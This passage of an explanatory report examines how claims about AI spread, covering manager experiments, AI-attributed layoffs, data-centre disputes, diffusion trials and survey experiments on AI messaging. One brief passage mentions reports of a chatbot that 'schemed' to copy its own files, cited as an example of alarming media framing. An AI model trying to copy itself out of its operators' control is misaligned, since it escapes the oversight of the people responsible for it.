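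Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed both claims. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying the work, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to the *New York Times*' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

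Two groups searching similar data could well find the same thing independently, in which case the Copenhagen team was first and Claude's achievement was still real. A full record of the instructions people gave the agents would help settle how much of the work was Claude's. Retellings could also overstate the discovery's uses. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, so anyone who told an audience that AI had invented a new gene-editing tool was claiming far more than the evidence supported.

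### What managers do with the news

At work, most people hear about AI from a manager who has picked up claims elsewhere. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, a working paper from the Melbourne Institute, tested how managers respond to such claims. In November 2025 they recruited managers online in the US and the UK and randomly assigned 1,995 of them to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long with the same narrator. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another on how it may displace workers, and the third, for the control group, gave neutral facts about AI companies.

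The managers then reported how likely they were to adopt or cut back AI in their teams, whether they would advocate expanding its use, and how they expected staff numbers to change. The researchers combined the answers into indices and measured differences in units of the control group's standard deviation.

| Outcome | Effect of the displacement video | Effect of the productivity video |
|---|---|---|
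| Plans to adopt AI, and advocacy for it | 0.4 to 0.5 SD lower | No significant change |
| Expected staff numbers | 0.2 SD lower | No significant change |
| Advocacy for hiring over layoffs | No significant change | No significant change |

About two-thirds of the managers who saw the displacement video scored below the control group's average on plans for AI, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. That is a big effect for a two-minute video. A lower opinion of AI's benefits accounted for about half of it and greater concern about AI's risks for the other half, although this kind of analysis can't rule out that the video affected plans in other ways.

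Managers who learned that AI can replace workers planned to hire fewer people, as one might expect, but also to buy less AI. Merritt and colleagues interpret this as a preference for keeping things as they are. The drop in plans for AI was larger among managers who had expected to hire, which fits this interpretation, but the researchers didn't ask managers to explain their answers. The fall in expected staff numbers came mainly from the American managers, though the difference between the countries was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the managers' circumstances.

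The productivity video may have failed because its message was not new to the managers. Before watching anything, over 70% of them felt positive about AI, and only 13% expected it to displace workers. But in teams that rarely used AI, the video raised advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations. A chief executive who wants managers to adopt AI may therefore gain little by praising it to those who already use it.

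The managers answered minutes after watching the video, on a paid survey site whose users are more comfortable with technology than most people. Merritt and colleagues measured intentions, which a manager whose director wants more AI may not act on. The study didn't ask what managers would tell their staff, but it did ask about advocating or opposing AI inside the company, which is similar. If a single video can change those intentions, a series of alarming podcasts might too.

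Claims also get distorted as they pass up through a company. Merritt and colleagues compared more than 20 surveys of AI use and found that senior leaders reported far more use than workers did, with managers in between. Some of the gap comes from differences in questions and samples, but a chief executive who tells investors that the whole company uses AI may be wrong. Merritt and colleagues also cite a study of Pakistani football factories, where workers who didn't want a cost-saving technology misled the owners about it, and adoption stayed puzzlingly low.

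### Blaming layoffs on AI

The chief executive of a software company that hired too many people in 2021 and has since lost customers might say that 500 layoffs are happening because AI lets the company do more with fewer people, which sounds better than admitting that it misjudged demand. A reporter might quote that explanation. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs by the reason the employer gives, would then add 500 to its total for AI, and a podcaster might tell listeners that AI has taken that many more jobs, without anyone having checked whether AI is doing the work.

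Critics call this AI washing. Challenger counted about 55,000 American job cuts attributed to AI in 2025, roughly 5% of all the cuts it recorded. The count relies on employers' explanations, and even an employer who cites AI honestly may mean that the software already does the work, that it is expected to do so soon, or that the company is cutting wages to pay for data centres. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026), Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan report that most of the roughly 1,000 executives they surveyed had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

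Companies' explanations for job cuts can be unstable, as Amazon's were in 2025. In June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. When the company cut 14,000 corporate jobs that October, its message to employees mentioned that AI was transforming business, and many people concluded that AI was behind the cuts. Days later Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now".

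Employers also have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI. In March 2025, New York State added a box to its layoff notices for companies to tick if automation was a cause. No company ticked it for most of the first year, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among those filing. Executives who find AI a useful explanation for investors may find it awkward to give the same explanation to a labour department.

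Independent evidence from 2025 suggested that few layoffs were due to AI. In a New York Fed survey that summer, 1% of service firms in the region reported laying people off because of AI in the previous six months. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records, found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. But Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using American payroll data, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Layoff counts can miss such declines because companies can shrink by not hiring. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The company shrank largely by not replacing people who left. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting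 human agents again.

All of this evidence predates the AI agents of 2026, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is good evidence that companies exaggerated AI's part in earlier layoffs, but much weaker evidence about the layoffs announced this autumn.

### False claims to investors

What managers tell their staff about AI is largely unregulated, but lying to investors about it is illegal. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which together paid $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use clients' data in AI that picked investments. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

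In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but people were helping with the vast majority of orders. In April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers abroad were making them by hand.

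In each of these cases, somebody could check a claim about an existing product against the product itself. Predictions are much safer to make. Since 1995, American law has largely protected listed companies' forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings that things may turn out differently. An executive who predicts that AI will do half of the company's accounting by 2028 probably won't have to prove it, but may have to if the claim is that AI already does.

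That protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful about the acceleration threshold in its filing than Kavukcuoglu had in a newspaper interview. But filings are biased too, because lawyers list every conceivable risk in case shareholders later sue over an omission. A warning about AI in a filing is therefore partly legal protection, and journalists misread it when they quote it as a confession.

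## Local community leaders

No securities law covers what a librarian tells visitors about AI, but visitors can come back and complain if it was wrong. Much the same is true of union officials, teachers, local councillors and the heads of civic associations. Like clergy, they know their audience, answer its questions and are still there when a claim fails, whereas podcasters rarely have to face angry listeners in person. In *I've Had Enough*, Townes (2026) describes a public meeting in Lee County, North Carolina, about data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI and other online services. Mark Mansfield, a landowner who had never spoken at such a meeting, pointed at the county commissioners and promised to vote them out.

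Like pastors and managers, local leaders usually learn about AI at second or third hand. Knowing their members helps union officials explain what a claim about AI would mean for members' jobs, but it doesn't help them judge whether the claim is true.

People take technical questions to local leaders even when those leaders aren't experts. Before a typhoid vaccine trial in Malawi, some parents asked a headmistress whether it was all right to bring their children, according to a trial worker in *Community Engagement Before Initiation of Typhoid Conjugate Vaccine Trial in Schools*. Trial staff could answer the headmistress's own questions, but a head teacher whose pupils ask whether AI will make a nursing degree pointless has nobody comparable to call.

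### Who spreads news in a village

The best evidence that local people can spread information comes from two randomised trials in India, neither of them about AI. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, first told three or five households in each of 213 villages in Karnataka that anyone who rang a free number would win cash or a mobile phone. The researchers picked the households at random in a third of the villages, picked respected elders in another third, and in the rest picked people whom neighbours had named as good at spreading news.

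On average, 8.1 households called in villages where the message went to randomly chosen people, 6.9 where it went to elders and 11.7 where it went to the named spreaders. Villages had nearly 200 households, so even the best method got about 6% of them to call. The difference between spreaders and randomly chosen people could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The evidence is stronger when comparing villages where at least one named spreader got the message, by design or by luck, with villages where none did. Villages where a spreader got it had 3.8 more calls on average, a 65% increase (p = 0.04).

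The second trial dealt with a more important subject, childhood vaccination. In 521 villages in Haryana, where few children were fully immunised, the researchers recruited six people per village and reminded them twice a month to tell others about vaccination camps. For a year, they counted the children who came to the camps.

| How the researchers chose the six people | Children vaccinated at an average monthly camp |
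|---|---|
| At random | 18.1 |
| Neighbours trusted them | 19.9 |
| Neighbours trusted them and thought them good at spreading news | 20.5 |
| Neighbours thought them good at spreading news | 23.0 |

The named spreaders brought in 27% more children than the random picks (p = 0.05), although the paper's abstract gives 22%. The two middle groups did not clearly differ from either of the others, so looking for trusted people brought no clear gain. Directly texting a third or two-thirds of the families who had already attended a camp also had no clear effect.

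It is odd that neighbours could pick the right people, because villagers often don't know who is friends with whom. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that they simply notice whose news they keep hearing. Their measure of a good spreader, called diffusion centrality, is the expected number of times that people hear a piece of news that starts with one person. If everyone passes news to each contact with probability q, then over two rounds of conversation it is

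D = q × (number of contacts) + q² × (total number of contacts those contacts have)

Suppose q is 0.5. A person with six contacts, each of whom has two, scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 12 = 6. A person with four contacts, each of whom has ten, scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 40 = 12. A mayor who knows many people slightly may therefore spread news less well than a school secretary who knows four talkative parents. Centrality didn't explain all the extra calls in Karnataka, so neighbours may also have picked people who were charismatic or influential.

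Both messages were short, easy to check and true for as long as they mattered. Villagers could ring the number, or go to the camp and see whether a nurse was there. A claim that AI will soon do the accounts for every small business has none of these qualities and may be out of date before it spreads through the village. The trials also measured how many people called and how many children came, not whether the message was passed on accurately. People who are good at spreading news would presumably spread a false claim just as well, and trust may matter more when listeners can't check what they hear.

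### Messengers and people who have already said no

Islam, Kusnadi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy using Local Ambassadors*, studied 3,254 adults in 279 villages in West Java, Indonesia, in 2022. All were still unvaccinated against Covid-19 more than a year after the rollout began. Trained local ambassadors visited each person at home twice. The researchers randomly assigned each village one of three kinds of ambassador: community health workers, influential people whom respondents had nominated, or ordinary residents.

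Only about 3.6% of respondents got vaccinated, and the kind of ambassador made no difference. Respondents thought the nominated ambassadors explained the vaccines best, but they didn't learn more from them or act more on what they heard. The share who gave fear of side effects as their reason for refusing fell from 25% to 12%, but every village got visits, so the trial can't show whether the visits caused the drop. People with firm views on AI may be more like these villagers than like the parents in Haryana, who mostly needed to know when to turn up.

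### Turning AI into water and power bills

Local leaders often turn AI from a global question, such as whether it will destroy jobs worldwide, into questions a council can vote on, such as how much water a data centre will use and who will pay for the power lines. In Indiana, Kerwin Olson's consumer group, Citizens Action Coalition, calculated that households paid 17.5% more for utilities in 2025 than the year before, according to Fortune (2025). Residents can compare that figure with their own bills, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from data centres.

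Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to analyse 798 Reddit posts about data centres. Of the arguments against data centres, 42.8% concerned water, power and other resources, and 34.2% concerned secrecy and disputed choices of site. But the researchers had told the model to label posts that raised concerns about water or electricity as opposed to data centres, which made it more likely that resources would top the list. The complaint about secrecy has some basis. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) reports that elected officials often sign nondisclosure agreements with developers. Officials who have signed one can't answer residents' questions, and so lose the main advantage a local leader has over a podcaster.

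Observers disagree about how much of the opposition to data centres is about AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NPR that it also reflects fears that AI will take jobs or eliminate humanity. Andy Masley, a blogger who thinks many of the environmental complaints are mistaken, disagrees. When Gallup asked opponents in May 2026 to give their reasons in their own words, at most 27% mentioned AI. Masley adds that registered voters went from evenly split on a nearby data centre in August 2025 to 71% opposed the following May, while general concern about AI barely changed.

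This is decent evidence that few people consciously object to data centres because of AI. But even if worry about AI has not grown, people could now be directing some of it at data centres. Masley himself cites a poll in which an AI data centre was less popular than a traditional one, though he notes that the AI ones are often far bigger. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that most people weighed at least five factors from a list that included AI development. The list probably raised the figures, as in Barna's survey of pastors, so this finding may overstate AI's role as much as Gallup's open question understates it.

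Masley also describes how a figure about electricity prices came to be misreported. Bloomberg reported a 267% rise in a wholesale price, which Masley traces to one point on the grid near a closed nuclear plant in New York. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that CBS News then presented it as a rise in household bills. Politicians including Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the mistake. A councillor who quoted Warren would be the fourth source to pass on the figure.

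Some of the fears about data centres are justified, though. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) lists fines for noise in Michigan and reports of low water pressure near data centres in Georgia. It also describes an Oregon law that makes large data centres cover their share of grid costs. The state's biggest utility raised rates for those data centres by 30% and cut households' rates by 1.3%. Whether neighbours pay more therefore depends a good deal on rules politicians set.

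### Project Blue

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3 to 2 to sell land for Project Blue, a pair of data centres that also needed the city of Tucson's approval. Opponents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition, which handed out flyers and campaigned on social media. According to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson residents divided over data center at community meeting*, one member, the science teacher Eliseo Gomez, feared that his students would lose their favourite field trip, to the Santa Cruz River. Tucson's city manager, Tim Thomure, recommended the project, drawing on his years running the city's water utility.

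The two sides were often talking about different quantities of water. The City of Tucson promised in a fact sheet, *Project Blue* (2025), that the project would be "water positive". The Arizona Mirror (2025) reported that Thomure put its net water use at zero because the developer would offset what it used by paying for things like leak repairs. But according to Smith (2025), in *Tucson deal*, the city's documents showed that the finished site would use more water than four golf courses and more power than any other customer of the local electricity company. Before those documents came out, the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting (AZCIR, 2025) had pointed out in a fact check that the proposal gave no daily figure for water and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the developer's pledge.

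Opponents also questioned the project's effect on jobs. The online petition *Tell Tucson City Council to Stop Project Blue AI Center in Tucson* predicted a "small handful" of permanent positions and said AI would probably replace far more work than the project created.

| Claim | Who made it | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Net water use would be zero | City manager | Possible, if the developer delivered every offset |
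| The site would use a great deal of water | Opponents | The city's documents agreed, before offsets |
| About 180 permanent jobs | Developer | A forecast, with no mechanism to guarantee it, according to a critic |
| A "small handful" of permanent jobs | Petition | Too low if the forecast was right, though 180 is few for a $3.6 billion project |
| AI will replace more work than the project creates | Petition | No document about the site could settle it |

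Only the last claim is about what AI can do, and it is the one local evidence couldn't test. The council rejected the project that August, so nobody found out whether the offsets would have worked. Retellings also changed details. The Arizona radio station KZMK wrote that the developers had promised to use 100% reclaimed water, but the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* web page had allowed for minor amounts of drinking water.

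### What a package of benefits does to a poll

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Gallup found that 70% opposed local AI data centres, including 63% of Republicans, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Opposition may be lower in the Annenberg survey partly because it had a neutral option and partly because Gallup's question mentioned AI.

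A third poll suggests that these views are easy to change. Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults in May 2026 and found 47% opposed and 34% in favour. After the pollsters described subsidised internet, lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs, school funding, renewable energy and water protections, 24% were opposed and 50% in favour. Opposition fell by 23 points but support rose by only 16, so some opponents became unsure rather than supportive.

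Morning Consult ran this poll with the Washington AI Network, a forum for companies, officials and others, and they released it on the day of the network's gala. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Build American AI among the gala's sponsors, all of which would gain if data centres were easier to build. The poll may still accurately measure what people think of that package, but few towns will be offered it. Tucson's developer forecast 180 permanent jobs, not 500, and residents there doubted the promises as much as they disliked the building. No single benefit was enough to offset opposition.

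Cash may be even less persuasive. In October 2026 Heatmap, a climate news outlet, asked 2,500 registered voters how much money they would accept to have a data centre built near them, and most chose the option that no amount was enough. Hypothetical money is easy to refuse, but Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) also reports that residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, compared a developer's real offer of $10,000 each to a bribe.

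Most people's opinions of data centres probably rest on what they have heard. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites a Pew poll in which living near an existing or planned data centre made little difference to people's views.

### How restrictions spread

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 42 local ballot questions about data centres, and the restrictive side won every one, with a median of 77% of the vote. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, found that most of these places had voted Republican in 2024. Voters approved 29 questions that proposed or supported restrictions, so the paper's abstract is inaccurate in saying that voters rejected 42 data-centre proposals. The places are not a random sample, because a town with no dispute has little reason to hold a vote.

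By October, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions, and 256 of those counties had no recorded project. Many councils were therefore acting on what they had heard from elsewhere. Local leaders may have spread the idea of restrictions, but the evidence is thin. In the three months after a county adopted a restriction, non-neighbouring counties where the same opposition group was active adopted their own in 14 of 202 county-months, compared with about one in 900 county-months overall. After adjusting for other differences, Miklian couldn't rule out that sharing a group had no effect. In a check of 100 records of where groups were active, the sources fully supported only seven and partly supported ten.

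Local news doesn't clearly explain the spread either. In 60% of counties with at least three outlets and 40% of counties with fewer, journalists had reported on a project by the month it first appeared in the records. But 11 of the 82 counties with this coverage later adopted restrictions, compared with 10 of the 82 without it.

### Training people to explain AI

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with about $23 million in backing from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, mainly to use AI in their own work. That may help them explain chatbots to parents, but it won't equip them to judge forecasts about jobs or catastrophes. The companies funding the academy also sell AI products. The number of teachers trained is a poor measure of success because it doesn't show what they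 tell other people.

Councillors can turn to written guides. *EJAI* (2026), a paper on AI tools for data-centre disputes, lists a primer from the National League of Cities and a set of questions for officials from Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies. The City of Linn Valley's *A non-partisan guide* teaches residents to check claims for themselves, "including what the City says". Its advice to be suspicious of "always" and "never", as in claims that data centres never use water or always drain a town dry, should stay useful as facts about AI change.

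Vaccination campaigns show how hard it is to tell whether training works. *Evaluation of a Community COVID-19 Vaccine Ambassador Train-the-Trainer Program* found that American volunteers felt better informed and more confident, and had successful conversations with about 134 people within two weeks, but these results were self-reported. A trial in southern Nigeria used a stricter test. It trained traditional and religious leaders in 48 villages and compared those villages with 48 that had only routine care, according to *Cost-effectiveness analysis of an intervention project engaging Traditional and Religious Leaders*. *Health communication strategies to address parental vaccine hesitancy regarding childhood vaccination* reports that the trial found no evidence that more children were up to date with their vaccines (p = 0.69). A wider review, described in the University of Bristol's *Involving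 community members alongside healthcare professionals and easier access*, concluded that trusted community members help overall, but that the best approach varies between populations.

Some community leaders would rather leave technical explanations to experts. Those interviewed for *It's no use saying it in English*, a study of Covid-19 messages for minority-language communities, questioned whether leaders without medical training should be spokespeople, and wanted health workers to talk to residents one to one. The equivalent for AI would be to bring someone who tests AI systems to the union hall or library and have the local leader ask the questions that members would ask.

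## How much messages about AI change beliefs

The study in southern Nigeria compared villages whose religious leaders were trained with 48 other villages, and found that the training had not clearly raised vaccination. Survey experiments test messages about AI in the same way, with people instead of villages. Researchers recruit a few thousand people, randomly assign some of them to read a message, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the readers end up more worried than the non-readers by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. An ordinary poll might find that people who listen to gloomier podcasts are more worried about AI, but it can't rule out that they chose those podcasts because they were already worried.

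Experiments can also separate the effects of a message's content, wording and speaker by changing one and holding the others fixed. When a podcaster says that a chatbot "schemed" to copy itself, listeners may respond to the claim that a model tried to copy its files, to the word "schemed", or to a speaker they like.

### Working out the size of an effect

Take ten people who rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10. Five read nothing and answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The other five read an article about an AI accident and answer 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The averages are 5 and 6, so the article appears to raise worry by one point. Whether that is a lot depends on how widely people's answers differ anyway, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. The non-readers' answers lie 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points from their average. Squaring these distances and adding them gives 20, dividing by one less than the number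 of people gives 5, and the square root of 5 is 2.24. The readers' answers have the same spread, so:

effect = (readers' average − non-readers' average) / SD = (6 − 5) / 2.24 = 0.45 SD

If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader is then more worried than about two-thirds of the non-readers. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes results from a 10-point scale comparable with results from a 7-point scale.

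With only five people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The standard error, which estimates how much the difference would vary if researchers repeated the experiment on new people, is 2.24 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 1.4 points, more than the one-point difference. With 200 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.22 points, and a one-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

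An effect of 0.45 SD would be large for a message. The video creators in the 2024 field experiment moved their followers' policy views by about 0.1 SD over several months, though the two-minute video on job displacement moved managers' plans for AI by 0.4 to 0.5 SD within minutes. The size of an effect can also depend heavily on which belief is measured. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), telling 10,527 people that scientists agree humans are changing the climate reduced misperceptions of the scientific consensus by 0.47 SD, but only slightly increased people's own belief in climate change.

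The size of a measured effect depends as much on the comparison group as on the question. In the experiment on health advice from generative AI, perceived risk differed between the groups by roughly one standard deviation. The gap is probably so large partly because one group had read about risks and the other about benefits.

### What the message says

An early experiment on AI, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Adding pictures, including menacing AIs from films, made no difference.

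Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to read one of four short texts or nothing. Two of the texts presented AI as good for the environment, for instance because it can cut buildings' energy use, and two presented it as a huge consumer of electricity. People then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The table gives the differences from that group.

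| Outcome | Favourable text | Critical text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 (fragile) |

The effects were largest on the question the text addressed directly, and shrank as the questions became less related to the text. The favourable text raised support for a subsidy by 15 points, but the subsidy was for the kind of technology the text had praised. The 5.4-point rise in support for regulation was statistically significant only because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for a rise alone. A test for a change in either direction would have just missed the usual threshold.

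Some effects did spread. The favourable text made people 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot, which has little in common with an efficient thermostat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers group such products together as "AI". If so, a podcaster's story about one product could affect listeners' views of others. People who read any of the four texts also rated themselves about 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment than people who read none, perhaps because they hadn't considered that AI might both use and save energy.

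Forecasts seem to have weaker effects than descriptions. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 US adults. Three groups each read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in a particular year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which reprints their abstract, nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned. Reading a forecast raised concern about technological unemployment when the researchers combined the three groups, but did not change support for job retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income.

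*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's own news story about this result, is inconsistent. It reports near the top that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but further down that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The headline is also wrong, because the experiment tested whether forecasts changed how much people worried and didn't find that people were unworried. Sumner and colleagues counted similar problems in health news.

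Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026. That would be sensible, because the 2026 version described AI replacing software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, and nothing on that scale had happened by early December 2026. AI had, however, taken over a great deal of programming.

Messages can also tell people what scientists agree on. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The messages made people perceive more agreement among scientists. People who perceived more agreement tended to have more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with greater support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. Favourable beliefs mattered more among people who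 doubted that scientists work well together, while hope mattered more among people who trusted them to.

This indirect evidence is weaker than a simple comparison of averages, because the researchers randomised the message but not the hope, and hopeful people may support AI research for other reasons. Consensus messaging also requires a real consensus, and AI researchers have none on the largest risks, so an honest consensus message about AI has to be quite narrow.

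### How the message says it

Critics of AI coverage often object to language that makes software sound like a person, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates", because they fear it leads people to overestimate what AI can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing real news articles, press releases and white papers into pairs that differed only in wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The reading packets were seven or eight pages long and covered either chatbot technology or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products.

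Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The analysis included the 815 of 900 recruits who passed the reading tests.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are if the wording had no effect with how probable they are if it did. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence either way. When the researchers pooled the data on chatbots and recommendation systems, the results favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 outcomes. When they analysed each technology separately, the results favoured it on 7 outcomes for chatbots and 10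 for recommendation systems, and most of the others were inconclusive.

Two earlier studies that they cite, one on AI products in general and one on AI in cars, also found no overall effect of this kind of language. A podcaster who says a chatbot "wants" something may therefore do less damage than one who doesn't mention that a test was artificial. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which compared the two mistakes directly.

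To check that a single sitting could change beliefs at all, Hou and colleagues gave another group unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. They chose this kind of text partly because an earlier experiment by Palm and colleagues (2025) suggested that stressing risks can shape views of AI. The 97 readers in the final sample became much more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing. Their views on who is responsible for harm and on whether AI will replace workers changed little, so the effect was again strongest on beliefs close to the subject of the text.

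This part of the study is weaker than the rest because the researchers compared the readers with their own earlier answers instead of with a control group. For safety testing, they also asked different questions before and after, always in the same order, so some of the drop may come from the questions. The question about society was identical both times, which makes that result more convincing. People who had read the neutral packets answered the same surveys, so comparing the two groups would have solved most of the problem.

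### Who says it

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the source. Half of their texts came from a scientist reporting research, and half from a news outlet reporting what scientists had found. The critical text lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news. The favourable text raised them by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. Across many outcomes, the source clearly affected only people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge, and with that many comparisons, one such result is likely to occur by chance.

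Americans told Edelman that they trusted scientists who study AI more than technology journalists, but they may still react the same way to a paragraph from either. Brodeur and colleagues cite research on home heating in which four kinds of messenger were about equally effective, while changing the message had a substantial effect.

Intermediaries may still matter. Both versions of each text were based on scientific research, and neither source was someone the reader knew. A label at the top of a paragraph is a poor substitute for a host people have followed for years, and the effects in the field experiment with creators were largest among people who felt most connected to them.

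Meijuan Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment that compared a wider range of sources. Each of 635 Chinese adults read a mock Weibo post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. The dataset has a codebook but no findings. With only about 106 readers per source, the experiment would probably miss a difference between two sources smaller than about 0.4 SD, unless adjusting for the answers collected before reading makes the comparison more precise.

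Citing experts can backfire. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read an argument and estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising the estimates. Its claim was that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but the respondents' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A reader of the post suggested that people had moved towards the experts' lower number.

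This may help explain why a guest like Yampolskiy causes more alarm with a 30% figure than the survey of researchers would support. An accurate report of the median reassures someone who already thinks the chance is one in four.

### The argument over extinction warnings

People who want AI regulated disagree about whether to warn the public that AI could kill everyone. Opponents of such warnings argue that they don't get people to act, or that they distract attention from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfake pornography.

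Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through three years of prominent warnings, while interest in AI regulation rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

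To test their view, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Each person did this 15 times, which produced a ranking without anyone having to put all 18 messages in order. Messages about jobs ranked highest of the six themes, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction ranked last. Adults aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive to the extinction messages, ranking them fourth.

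The test is good evidence about which messages people prefer, but it can't show whether any of them works. It had no comparison group that saw no messages, so the message ranked last might still make people more likely to act than no message would, and the top one might not. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The team's own focus groups add to the doubt, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected losing theirs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

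Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested more directly whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between the groups.

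Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Assuming a typical SD of about 1.2 for such a question, these effects are roughly 0.2 SD. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on views of present harms.

| Question about present harms | Earlier experiment | Repeat, 4,800 people |
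|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How serious would they be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

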